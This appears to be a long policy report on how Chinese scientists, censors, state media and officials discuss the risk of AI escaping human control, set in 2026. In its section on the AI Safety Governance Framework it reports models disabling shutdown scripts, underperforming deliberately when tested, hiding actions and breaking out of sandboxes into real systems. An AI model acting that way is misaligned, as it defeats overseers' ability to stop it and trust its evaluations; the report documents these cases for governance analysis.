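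Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI*, a newsletter article on three other prominent scientists, argues that such statements are not meant for foreigners. Most of its sources are in Chinese and appeared on Chinese platforms, and many are speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. This makes it unlikely that the speakers were trying to deceive the West.

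The newsletter gives other reasons for caution. Well-connected people in China generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and some repeat messages they have been told to promote. Others may talk about AI safety because they want to belong to a global class of farsighted experts. But where the leadership has not yet settled on a view, scientists have considerable freedom to comment on their own field, so their statements are some guide to what they think.

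Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, was already writing about machines that surpass people in 2015. In an article that year, he found no fundamental barrier to building a "superbrain" and listed machines' ability to improve themselves among the forces that would lead to one. He was hopeful then and imagined that humanity might merge into something more magnificent, but he admitted he did not know whether people would meet angels or devils.

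By 2021 Huang was writing about countermeasures. In a paper with six co-authors, he identified three sources of danger in artificial general intelligence: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that people cannot control. The proposed remedies are less convincing. They first suggest instilling human values through evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection, but then concede that this would be extremely difficult and propose simulating an entire human brain instead. Logogram finds this muddled and suspects that such ideas have not been debated rigorously. If that is right, the lack of scrutiny would be one drawback of a quiet public discussion.

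In 2023 Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He has since said that the right response to the risks is to speed up defences, which he compared to building stronger shields rather than blunting a spear because it is too sharp. He has not renounced the letter, and in 2025 he credited it with delaying GPT-5. Logogram considers that claim implausible because OpenAI released several other major models in the meantime. Huang's own academy has not produced much safety research, so his call for stronger defences has had little visible effect even where he has the most influence.

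Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has done more to back his words with research. His "45-degree law" holds that safety and capabilities should advance at the same rate, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. It is the Chinese formula closest to the American idea of pacing. But when safety falls behind, developers can return to the line either by slowing capabilities or by speeding up safety work, and Zhou emphasises the second. His laboratory is one of the most active in China on AI safety and does much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. Logogram is less impressed by SafeWork-R1, the model meant to show that developers can build safety in from the start, because its training does not clearly differ from the usual methods.

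Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who helped found the field in China, worries about control for a different reason. In a 2022 speech, also at Wuzhen, he said he and his colleagues had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines approached human intelligence. "Unexpectedly, we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary," he said. He meant that neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, behave in ways their makers cannot reliably predict or explain. Zhang thinks intelligence and obedience inherently conflict, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons and was more concerned about deepfake fraud. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the dangers.

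Two of the scientists who speak about these dangers used to be executives. Zhou led AI research at the online retailer JD.com before he went to Shanghai, and Zhang Ya-Qin had left Baidu before he signed the 2023 statement. Whether someone in China speaks about these dangers therefore seems to depend partly on the post they hold. Someone who runs a laboratory or an institute can raise a danger without customers or shareholders asking what the company will do about it. But two cases don't show that leaving a company made either man more outspoken. Zhou's public interest in safety is fairly recent, but that may be because most of the technology that prompted it is recent too.

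Chinese scientists who are concerned about AI risk do not necessarily support the American executives. In CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI in Beijing and Singapore, says that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. The state press has published part of this view. Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, which appeared in the Global Times on 14 September 2026, carried the argument that no winner of the AI race could escape its risks and that only cooperation offered a way forward. The experts in that article acknowledge a shared danger but criticize Washington.

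Some Chinese experts have also voiced concerns about AI that have little to do with catastrophe. In June 2025, Thorbecke (2025) wrote in *Chinese Voices Have Started to Question the Hype Around AI* that caution in China had been "largely muted" until then, but that experts had begun to question the official push to adopt AI quickly. That subject is arguably more delicate than extinction, because it concerns a policy the government is carrying out now.

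### The Hong Kong forum of December 2026

Senior Chinese scientists replied to Amodei's and Altman's 30 November essays two days later, at a forum on AI governance at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said "development is paramount". He thought regulators should concentrate on making systems trustworthy rather than hold AI back over any single worry, The Free Press Journal reports, citing the South China Morning Post.

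Gao did make an exception for systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These were the only systems he wanted to restrict, according to a Russian account of the same speech in sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. The exception covers much of what the Americans mean by loss of control. Gao therefore seems to disagree with Amodei mainly about whether to slow all frontier AI development because of such systems, and less about which systems are dangerous.

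His proposal is hard to apply, however, because a regulator would have to recognise a system that can exceed its design limits before it does so. Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that even the developers of the most advanced models may be unable to predict when a model will exceed its limits. If he is right, a rule that covers only the dangerous systems may apply to them too late. That is the main argument for slowing development of all the most capable models, including those that turn out to be harmless.

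Recursive self-improvement is another difficult case, and the panellists reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with it. An AI system that trains its own successor may give the successor different goals without changing its own, and it is unclear from Gao's rule as reported whether this counts as a system rewriting its goals. Amodei wants to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement whether or not anyone has observed a change in goals.

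Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. He regards AI as a human-built engineering system, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation.

The comparison supports Gong's claim that rules and progress can go together, but it is a weaker argument against Amodei than Gong may have intended. Aviation authorities must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet after a crash. Amodei's proposed law is closer to this system than to letting the market set the pace.

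Gong called for the law to require companies to report AI incidents. He also wanted China and the US to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each side must report, so that the notification mechanism the two governments announced in September could start to work.

The forum shows that in December 2026 prominent Chinese figures could openly discuss runaway AI and suggest legal limits on it, while rejecting the American plan. Hong Kong has its own legal system and a more open internet than the mainland, so statements made there are weaker evidence of what people could say in Beijing. But Gao works in Shenzhen and advises the state, so he is unlikely to have relied on the location to protect him. The three speakers named in the reports lead research institutes or a state-backed laboratory, and none runs an AI company.

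### What the companies promise and publish

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, signed voluntary commitments to assess the most serious risks of their frontier models and to say when those risks would become intolerable. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, Zhipu (now Z.ai) was the only Chinese frontier company to sign. Carnegie called the absence of the others a substantial limitation.

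In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments under a Chinese industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers and to be more open about their safety practices. So the companies that stayed away from Seoul were willing to make some commitments of this kind. Perhaps they preferred a domestic agreement because signing it did not mean joining a process that Western governments had started.

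Their record on openness since then is mixed. Concordia AI found that five of China's ten leading AI companies reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. Chinese law does not require companies to test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so a company that runs such tests does more than the state asks.

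The US research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. Nine models had results by launch, and the researchers found no safety disclosure for 813, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

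The two figures are compatible because Concordia counts companies, while SemiAnalysis counts releases. Concordia includes any company that reports results at some point in a year, even if it reports none for most of its models. SemiAnalysis includes every release over almost six years, and Chinese developers release many models, including small ones and variants for which few people would expect a full safety report. The 3.6 percent therefore probably makes the companies look more careless about their strongest models than they are. A count of Chinese releases alone also doesn't show how much better American companies would do on the same test.

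The number of results available at launch is harder to excuse. Most of these developers release open-weight models, and they cannot take back downloaded copies. A test result published a month later can still warn users, but it cannot stop a dangerous model from spreading.

Published results are also a poor guide to how much testing companies do. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that companies may have tested in private, as DeepSeek reportedly does. A company that does this evidently takes the dangers seriously enough to spend money testing for them. But outsiders cannot check the quality of private tests, and other developers cannot learn from them.

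Publishing results gave five of the companies in Concordia's count an obvious way to set themselves apart from the five that did not. American executives argue publicly about such differences. Chinese AI companies compete at least as hard on price and speed, but they have had no comparable public dispute about safety. In the autumn of 2026, their founders and engineers criticised only the Americans over it.

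## Is talk of AI extinction risk censored in China?

Chinese news sites, bloggers and forum users discuss the possibility that AI will destroy humanity, and some of their articles reach large audiences. They are far more careful when discussing the Communist Party. Censors therefore seem to interfere mainly when discussion of AI risk becomes political. The evidence has gaps, however, partly because censors seldom explain what they remove.

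### How the state controls online speech

The written rules are broad. New rules for multi-channel networks, the agencies that support online creators, took effect on 1 September 2026. According to HRIC (2026), a monthly newsletter from the group Human Rights in China, these agencies must follow official priorities on politics and public opinion. The rules also prohibit broadly defined conduct involving negative information and divisive topics. A forecast of human extinction is negative, but whether it breaks the rules depends on who applies them.

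The state leaves much of the enforcement to the platforms. In 2021, guidelines from the central offices of the Party and the government set a goal for platforms to fulfil their "principal responsibility", which in practice makes them answerable for what their users post. In September 2025 the CAC penalised Xiaohongshu, an app known abroad as RedNote. It then announced measures against the microblogging site Weibo and the video app Kuaishou for promoting celebrity news and "undesirable" content, according to The Star's *China says combating 'malicious' content in two-month social media crackdown* (2025). Platforms may have to answer to the regulator if they delete too little, though deleting too much annoys some users.

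Platforms once relied mainly on people to find forbidden posts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that this became impossible as the number of Chinese internet users grew to 1.05 billion by 2023. WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, adopted AI tools that analyse text and images. Some also analyse sentiment, so they may flag a gloomy post even if it contains no forbidden word.

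The authorities also order platforms to remove particular items. In one leaked directive, the CAC ordered them to find, delete and block part of a documentary by Chai Jing about a leader of the Cultural Revolution. In July, HRIC (2026) reported that the website China Digital Times had published 718 directives sent to the video platform LeTV from 2017 to 2020, or roughly one every two days.

Companies keep their own lists of sensitive terms. A leaked ByteDance list from 2020 contains 5,241 terms, including political figures, historical events and places. It predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether ByteDance has since added terms about AI.

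On top of this daily work, the CAC runs campaigns called *qinglang*, or "clear and bright". Shijie Wang (2025), in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, traces them to 2016, when the first one mainly targeted child pornography, fraud and gore. Since 2020 the CAC has run several a year, often against loosely defined offences such as "harmful information". The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argues that the campaigns replace consistent and transparent rules, giving officials wide discretion to pursue vague violations and make examples of people.

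Zhang Xuefeng became such an example on 22 September 2025. He gave education advice to 65 million followers and often talked about how hard it was for graduates to find work. He lost all his accounts on the day the CAC announced a two-month campaign against "maliciously inciting negative emotions". The authorities gave no reason, but Shijie Wang thinks his remarks about jobs were the likely cause. The accounts came back a month later, again without explanation, and Zhang told viewers that every university major "has great potential".

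Other creators could learn from this without receiving an order. The China Media Project describes fear as the system's basic tool, since editors who can't see where the red lines are think twice and nervous platforms delete more. HRIC lists an essay titled "Eventually, We All Learned to Keep Quiet", written after discussion of a mass stabbing in Guangzhou was censored.

The system also makes odd mistakes. Tencent's QQ Space apparently blocked a video of a ceremony for the Party's 105th anniversary. Censors removed a provincial propaganda department's article about the troubles of local media within hours of its publication. The deletion or survival of one article about AI is therefore poor evidence of whether censors restrict the subject. Better evidence comes from what the campaigns are meant to cover and which subjects censors remove repeatedly.

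### Do the campaigns cover fear of AI?

The 2025 campaign against negative emotions is the most likely to affect warnings about AI, because one of its four targets was "promoting fear and anxiety". The others were antagonism between groups, online violence and excessive pessimism.

Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* summarises the CAC's notice. In the category of fear and anxiety, it lists false reports about disasters, rumours about the economy or public policy, and sensational "conspiracy theories". It also lists people who pose as experts and "peddle anxiety" to sell courses on subjects such as jobs and education. It mentions AI only as one of the tools for making violent or macabre material.

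The list thus omits anxiety about AI, but parts of the notice could still apply to it. Someone who falsely claims to be an expert, frightens people about losing their jobs to AI and then sells them a course fits the description well. Most of the offences under this heading involve fabrication or deceit, so the description does not fit a scientist who argues in good faith that AI could cause extinction.

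The heading on pessimism is more dangerous for such a scientist. It covers exaggerating isolated negative cases and using them to spread "nihilistic or world-weary outlooks on life", which a person can do without lying. An official who wanted to remove an essay on human extinction could probably cite that wording.

The known cases suggest that the CAC was targeting people other than those who warn about AI. Besides Zhang, the campaign targeted Hu Chenfeng, a commentator with more than 10 million followers who contrasted poorer, nationalist Chinese with the liberal middle class of the coastal cities. Douyin and Bilibili also removed creators who promoted "lying flat" (opting out of the struggle for success), according to Global Voices' *China's Cyberspace Administration is suppressing 'pessimistic and negative sentiments' online* (2025). Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers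 for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) connects the campaign with China's slowing economic growth, and the "doom" in its title refers to the economy.

Chen Deli of DeepSeek gave his warning about mass unemployment at a state-backed conference in Wuzhen that November, when the two-month campaign was due to end. He raised the same fear as Zhang, but he was telling conference attendees about jobs that AI might take years later, whereas Zhang was telling millions of people about the jobs they could not find now. Perhaps the authorities object more to complaints about present conditions than to frightening forecasts.

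Several campaigns in 2026 concerned AI more directly. In February the CAC began a month-long clean-up for the Spring Festival holiday. Its targets included the misuse of AI, misinformation and, once again, inciting negative sentiments (Jiang, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*, 2026). On 30 April it started a four-month campaign against AI-generated disinformation and low-grade content that it called "digital swill". Officials would also check whether AI models were properly registered (Xinhua, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026).

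According to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026), this second campaign also covered security threats from AI agents and data poisoning, which means planting bad material in the data that a model learns from. The CAC was therefore acting on some of the dangers that worry American executives, at least in their milder forms, so it would be strange for it to treat any mention of them as harmful.

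These reports describe AI as a source of bad content or as a product that needs supervision. They do not mention fear of AI as a target, though the full notices may give more detail. According to HRIC, the CAC had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts in its AI campaign by 2 September. These totals do not show whether any of the items were warnings about AI.

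Another campaign may matter more to critics of a particular Chinese developer. In 2026 the CAC ordered a two-month campaign against "malicious hyping" of information about companies (Sinocism's translation of the notice, 2026). A similar campaign in 2024 targeted accounts that spread false information about companies and entrepreneurs, sometimes to extort money. An article claiming that DeepSeek's next model might escape human control could get its writer into trouble during such a campaign, particularly if DeepSeek complained, whereas the same article about Anthropic would be much safer.

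### What the censors have removed

In the deleted articles that Yaqiu Wang lists, the writers who called for foreign AI tools or worried about an "AI island" cut off from the world were criticising the state's control of the internet and casting doubt on its policy of technological self-reliance. Neither view implies that AI is dangerous, and if anything these writers wanted more of it.

The warning about the quality of creative work is harder to explain this way. It is a complaint about AI itself, and a milder one than a warning of extinction. Censors may have removed it because it conflicts with the official drive to spread AI through the economy. But Wang describes the articles only briefly, so the censors may have objected to something else in them.

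The best-documented case is that of Lao Dongyan, the law professor at Tsinghua University. In 2019 she criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway. On 29 January 2022 she wrote on Weibo that the authorities were using the pandemic as a pretext to control people with technology. "Everything is done in the name of security or social stability," she wrote. The post disappeared within 20 minutes, according to the Indian research centre CCAS.

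That May, censors deleted another of her posts, which attacked the blanket surveillance of Chinese citizens under the zero-Covid policy. Two days later, according to the rights group FORUM-ASIA (2022), she posted on Weibo again, asking the highest judicial authorities to pay attention to the privacy risks of big data surveillance. Evidently she still had her account and had not yet been scared into silence.

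In September 2022, Lao's more than 400,000 followers found her account empty. Stella Chen of the South China Morning Post reported that it was unclear how or why, but the Party's national congress was a month away. Lao later warned that a proposed national digital ID system would greatly expand the state's power over people's lives. According to Yaqiu Wang, the authorities then deleted Lao's posts and suspended her account, and state media attacked her.

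Lao was writing about facial recognition, which depends on AI, but her concern was the power it gives the state. In the same year Zhang Bo, also of Tsinghua, gave his Wuzhen speech about losing control of AI. If alarm about AI were the problem, one would expect his speech to cause at least as much trouble as her posts, though the comparison isn't perfect because Zhang is a founder of his field and Lao was already known as a critic.

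Some complaints about AI are allowed. Yaqiu Wang says people can discuss job losses and scams, especially if they present these as matters of responsible governance. When a Chinese court ruled that a company could not fire a man on the grounds that AI had taken over his job, people widely discussed the case as an example of how to balance innovation with worker protection.

None of these accounts describes the deletion of a text about AI extinction, but this is only weak evidence that censors leave such texts alone. Wang was writing about resistance to AI in general, and HRIC follows mostly political cases, so neither was looking for such deletions. A post deleted before many people see it may also go unrecorded. A systematic search through archives of deleted Chinese posts would be a much better test.

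### Western warnings that stayed online

The most useful evidence about what remains online comes from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical at GovAI, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays. All four predict that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, will arrive within a few years.

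American writing on the risks of advanced AI includes Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, imagines a race to superintelligence between the US and China. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the US to keep its lead through a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence.

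Duff found more than 20 Chinese articles each for Amodei's essay and "AI 2027", 13 for "Situational Awareness" and only six for "Superintelligence Strategy". Interest in Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" revived about a year after it came out, when his hedge fund did well. Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates that total readership was probably over a million for Amodei's essay and "AI 2027", and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two.

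The best articles came from the WeChat accounts AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), which each have millions of followers. Large financial sites such as Sina Finance covered all four essays. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, discussions of "AI 2027" drew nearly 200,000 views and those of Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. These numbers are large for long essays about AI but tiny for a country with a billion internet users. Censors may watch the subject less closely because it mostly interests technology enthusiasts rather than a mass audience.

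Duff classed 85 percent of the sources, about 52 of the 61, as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essays' claims. He describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic, and some of it clearly was. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, AI Era compared the power of AI to a sword of Damocles and called Amodei "gentle and elegant". One Zhihu user pictured humanity in a car that has already gone over a cliff while the people in the back still discuss where to eat.

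But a neutral article is not necessarily sympathetic. Many technology sites just summarise what foreigners have written, and a writer who takes no position gives the authorities less to object to. We can therefore infer from the 85 percent figure that most of the articles did not mock or denounce the warnings, but we can infer little about how many of the writers believed them.

### What the Chinese versions left out

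All four essays treat competition between the US and China as a central theme, but only 43 percent of the Chinese sources mentioned it, usually in passing. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent for "The Adolescence of Technology". There were a little over 20 sources for each essay, so these shares represent about twelve articles and about four.

The essays themselves may partly explain the gap. "AI 2027" is hard to summarise without mentioning the race, because the race is its plot, whereas Amodei's essay can be summarised as a list of dangers. His claims about China are also more offensive to Beijing, since he presents the Communist Party as a threat that could lead to totalitarian rule through AI. Editors may also have become more cautious by 2026. The percentages don't show which of these explanations apply.

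Duff gives examples of how the Chinese versions removed references to China. An account called 硅星GenAI wrote in general terms about people misusing AI to seize power, where Amodei had written about the Chinese government. A recruitment company translated the essay and replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". AI Era published a shortened timeline of "AI 2027" without any of the events involving China.

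The financial news provider Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) translated almost all of Amodei's essay, including his general discussion of how authoritarian governments could misuse AI, but omitted the paragraph that singled out the Party.

Duff thinks that individual writers and editors probably made these changes without instructions from the state. The original essays appear to be freely accessible in mainland China, and some Chinese articles did discuss what the essays say about China. He adds that readers may simply be more interested in new technology than in geopolitics.

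A lack of interest could explain AI Era's shortened timeline, but it doesn't explain the two translations well. Wall Street News had already translated nearly everything, so one more paragraph would have taken little extra work. The recruitment company kept Amodei's argument but hid whom it was about. Both translations look like the work of people who knew which words might cause trouble. Duff is probably right that nobody ordered these particular changes, but editors who work under the threat of deletion can make them without being told to.

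Duff could only count articles that were online when he did his research. His percentages leave out any articles about extinction that censors had already deleted, and any that people decided not to write. Still, "AI 2027" appeared in April 2025 and Duff did his research in 2026, so any early articles he found had survived the campaign against negative emotions.

All his sources also discuss essays by foreigners. A blogger who summarises Amodei can say the opinions are Amodei's. The study doesn't show what would happen to a Chinese writer who made the same argument in his own name about Chinese companies. Liu Shengyu's blog post, in which he held back only on politics, is closer to that case.

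### How Chinese media covered the warnings of September 2026

In Duff's study, state-linked outlets played only a small part. The Paper, which he classes as state media, picked up "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". In April 2026, several Chinese sites ran a prominent commentary about an American panel on existential risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. The Chinese academics Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke at the panel. The commentary reported Sanders's fears and his idea of an international treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements.

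State media became much more visible in September. On 10 September, two days after Axios reported the Anthropic researchers' warning, Guangming Online carried the Global Times version under a headline that included "Doomsday Warning". In Cowhig's translation, the article said that AI might be accelerating towards a stage where nobody could control it, but that the researchers were not warning of an imminent high-level threat.

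An editor who had been unsure whether the subject was allowed now had a precedent from the official press. The CAC would have difficulty punishing a small website for "peddling anxiety" if the site had repeated what the Global Times had already printed.

But this coverage is politically useful because it describes American researchers' fear of American technology without addressing whether Chinese models could pose the same danger. Some Chinese media also accused US companies of "fear marketing" to protect their position, according to Hürriyet's *Yapay zeka kıyameti ne kadar olası?*, a Turkish summary of a New York Times report. A Chinese blogger quoted there compared Western fears of AI to *Frankenstein* and said that Chinese culture had no tradition of such stories.

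In May, Duff concluded that China had no coherent, state-led narrative about AI that could transform the world. By mid-September, one seemed to be taking shape. The foreign ministry was calling the American warnings "fearmongering", and the Global Times was publishing criticism of the American race mentality. These statements don't prevent anyone from writing about extinction, but cautious writers can infer from them which opinion about it is safe.

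### Where the limits seem to be

The Wall Street News translation of Amodei's essay is the best single piece of evidence on what is forbidden. It omitted only the paragraph about the Party and kept his alarm about AI, which runs through the whole essay. The kept and omitted passages had the same author, publisher and readers, and differed only in content. Together with the coverage in the state press, this makes a general ban on discussing AI extinction very unlikely.

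Criticism of the Party is clearly off limits, and criticism of state surveillance is close to it, as Lao's case shows. Censors respond less predictably to criticism of national AI policy. They removed articles about foreign tools and an "AI island", but Chinese experts who questioned the official push for rapid adoption in 2025 apparently kept their platforms. The response probably depends on the size of the audience, how the critic words the criticism and whether the leadership has already decided.

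Writers in China can say that AI might escape human control, but a warning about extinction can move from permitted to forbidden topics within a few sentences. The obvious next questions are whether the government is doing enough about the risk, whether China should give up its target for spreading AI agents, and whether anyone should trust the Party with such powerful machines. None of the articles described here shows how far a Chinese writer could go with those questions.

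American executives spend much of their time on this part of the argument. Amodei says what laws Congress should pass, and Altman has publicly contradicted the president. A Chinese chief executive could probably repeat the Global Times' account of runaway AI without much risk from the censors. But he could not safely make demands of the government or contradict it, so his warning would not sound much like Amodei's.

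## What is the Chinese government's own position on AI escaping control?

China's leaders treat AI escaping human control as a real danger, and Xi Jinping has raised it himself. In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he said that AI should "always remain under human control", Reuters reported. He asked the authorities to watch for risks in the technology itself and those that follow from it. He repeated the point about human control during his visit to Washington in September and, according to Lee, called on China and the US to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

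These phrases don't make clear what Xi thinks might go wrong or what he would have developers do about it. Officials and experts below him have written about both in more detail. They take the danger seriously, but they propose monitoring, technical standards and state supervision rather than the slower development that Amodei and Altman want.

### What the Framework describes

The fullest official account is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures. The standards committee TC260 writes it under the guidance of the CAC, with help from research institutes and companies. Some people in the industry have therefore contributed to the government's description of runaway AI.

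In the first edition, from September 2024, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI system acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control. In the second edition, a year later, they added that the system's intelligence might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap, and they made preventing loss of control one of the document's principles. Reuters found an expert commentary on the CAC's website explaining that this principle concerned threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, interpreted the second edition as a roadmap for future standards and saw in it growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

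The third edition came out on 14 September 2026 at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). That was two days after Amodei's essay, but a bilingual document of about 130 pages can hardly have been a reply to him. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to improve itself recursively and that its progress is feeding on itself. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this progress will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. Amodei's case for pacing also starts from recursive self-improvement.

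The earlier scenarios concerned the future, but the new edition also has a box about behaviour that, according to industry reports, has already occurred. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolated environments and into real systems. The box names no company, but the last case resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July.

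TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and its safety tests harder to trust. Unreliable tests are an awkward problem for Beijing because the emerging Chinese system, as CNA describes it, relies on developer obligations, official standards, security assessments and outside testing, without the monitors inside companies that Anthropic wants. If a model can recognise a test and hide its abilities, an assessment may miss the behaviour that most worries the drafters. Monitors inside a company could miss it too, but they would at least see how the model behaves in everyday use.

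The drafters also briefly come close to the subject of extinction. They want timely action against risks to the public's rights, national security and "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), and they want researchers to work on shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. But they don't call for slowing down, and in the same principles they call AI innovation and development the "first priority". They encourage regulators to tolerate new uses of AI and leave room for mistakes, for example by letting companies try out products under supervision.

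The catalogue shows how broadly the word *anquan* is used. Its supply-chain risks include countries using export controls to cut others off from chips and software. An American safety researcher would be unlikely to list a chip embargo alongside a model that refuses to shut down. The catalogue also acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, which are a Chinese speciality, and that developers cannot repair every copy.

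### The security minister's six risks

The day before the Framework appeared, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published his essay on AI in a magazine run by the CAC. The finance site JRJ carried the Chinese text of his six categories of risk:

- **Political security:** hostile forces can use AI to spread rumours cheaply and threaten the political system.
- **Cyberattacks:** models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it much easier to find software flaws and combine them into attacks on vital infrastructure.
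- **Espionage:** foreign agencies use AI to collect secrets, while careless Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products.
- **Technological imbalance:** certain countries invoke national security to restrict technology, monopolise standards and build closed systems.
- **Social governance:** opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify prejudice, automated decisions blur responsibility, and the law struggles to keep up.
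- **War:** AI has moved from a supporting role to a key one on the battlefield, as in the conflict between the US, Israel and Iran.

Chen's six categories do not include loss of control. Thorbecke also noted in The Straits Times that the essay does not mention human extinction. In most of the categories, the danger comes from people, usually foreigners. Even in his passage on automated hacking, a country or an organisation is behind the attack.

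Chen's job probably explains much of this omission, since his ministry pursues spies and political enemies rather than AI systems that go wrong by themselves. The Framework, which TC260 published a day later, does cover agents that decide on their own to attack another system while carrying out a legitimate task. Chen's omission is therefore weak evidence that the government dismisses the risk, and better evidence of which risks the security service ranks highest.

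The essay also was not a response to the Americans' calls for a slowdown. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, found no mention of those calls in the essay and no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

Chen's remedies include firm Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI safety and regular guidance for companies and government departments, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. He also wants more research on Chinese chips and software. In Cowhig's translation, Chen says the leadership's policy treats innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as "the baseline requirement". Chen regards dependence on foreign technology as a danger in itself, so he has a reason to want faster Chinese progress, even though a security minister might be expected to argue for restraint.

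### The answer to Amodei

On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only harm the global governance of AI. According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), he was answering a question about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten US national security. Many reports treat "fearmongering" as China's verdict on the extinction warnings. Guo may have had those warnings in mind too, but he was asked about the threat from China.

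He sounded quite different the next day, when asked about AI experts' warnings about the technology itself. He said AI was developing at "an incredible speed" and that it was important to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that he also said no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that China wanted the United Nations to play the main role. He did not mock the warnings or take up the idea of a slowdown.

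The commerce ministry's charge of "technological hegemony" is less well sourced than Guo's second statement. Stan took the charge from the Global Times, whereas the foreign ministry posted Guo's statement on its own website. Stan remarks that the ministry responded to one executive's blog as if the US government had written it. The reaction is less strange from Beijing's side, since Amodei had asked Washington to tighten its existing chip controls.

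In these statements the two ministries objected to American dominance, confrontation and the exclusion of China. Neither claimed that AI could not escape control. They also did not say how fast companies should develop AI, so they rejected pacing partly by omission.

State newspapers went further. The phrase "Cold War playbook" comes from a Global Times editorial of 13 September, not from a ministry. The Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. It also used the danger he described as an argument against his plan, saying that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control".

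China Daily's editorial the following day called the agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies in the US and keep investors enthusiastic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes a more conciliatory passage from the editorial, urging China and the US to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone.

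On 18 September the Global Times added interviews with Chinese analysts. One of them, Zhang Xiaorong, said the leading companies were trying to turn a temporary technical lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. The reporters also noted that Amodei's essay had appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans to go public. They acknowledged legitimate safety concerns that required global discussion.

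Editors at state newspapers would be unlikely to attack a plan that the leadership favoured, so these articles give some indication of the official mood, though they are not government policy. The newspapers and the analysts they chose made the accusations about investors and share sales. Guo made neither accusation in the remarks quoted from him.

### Who wants control and who wants speed

The division Lee describes, in which the security ministry and the CAC favour control and the economic agencies favour speed, helps explain why the official texts call for both. The target for the use of AI agents and new smart devices rises from 70 percent in 2027 to 90 percent in 2030. Local officials also want to move quickly, to show that they have built computing centres and put AI to use.

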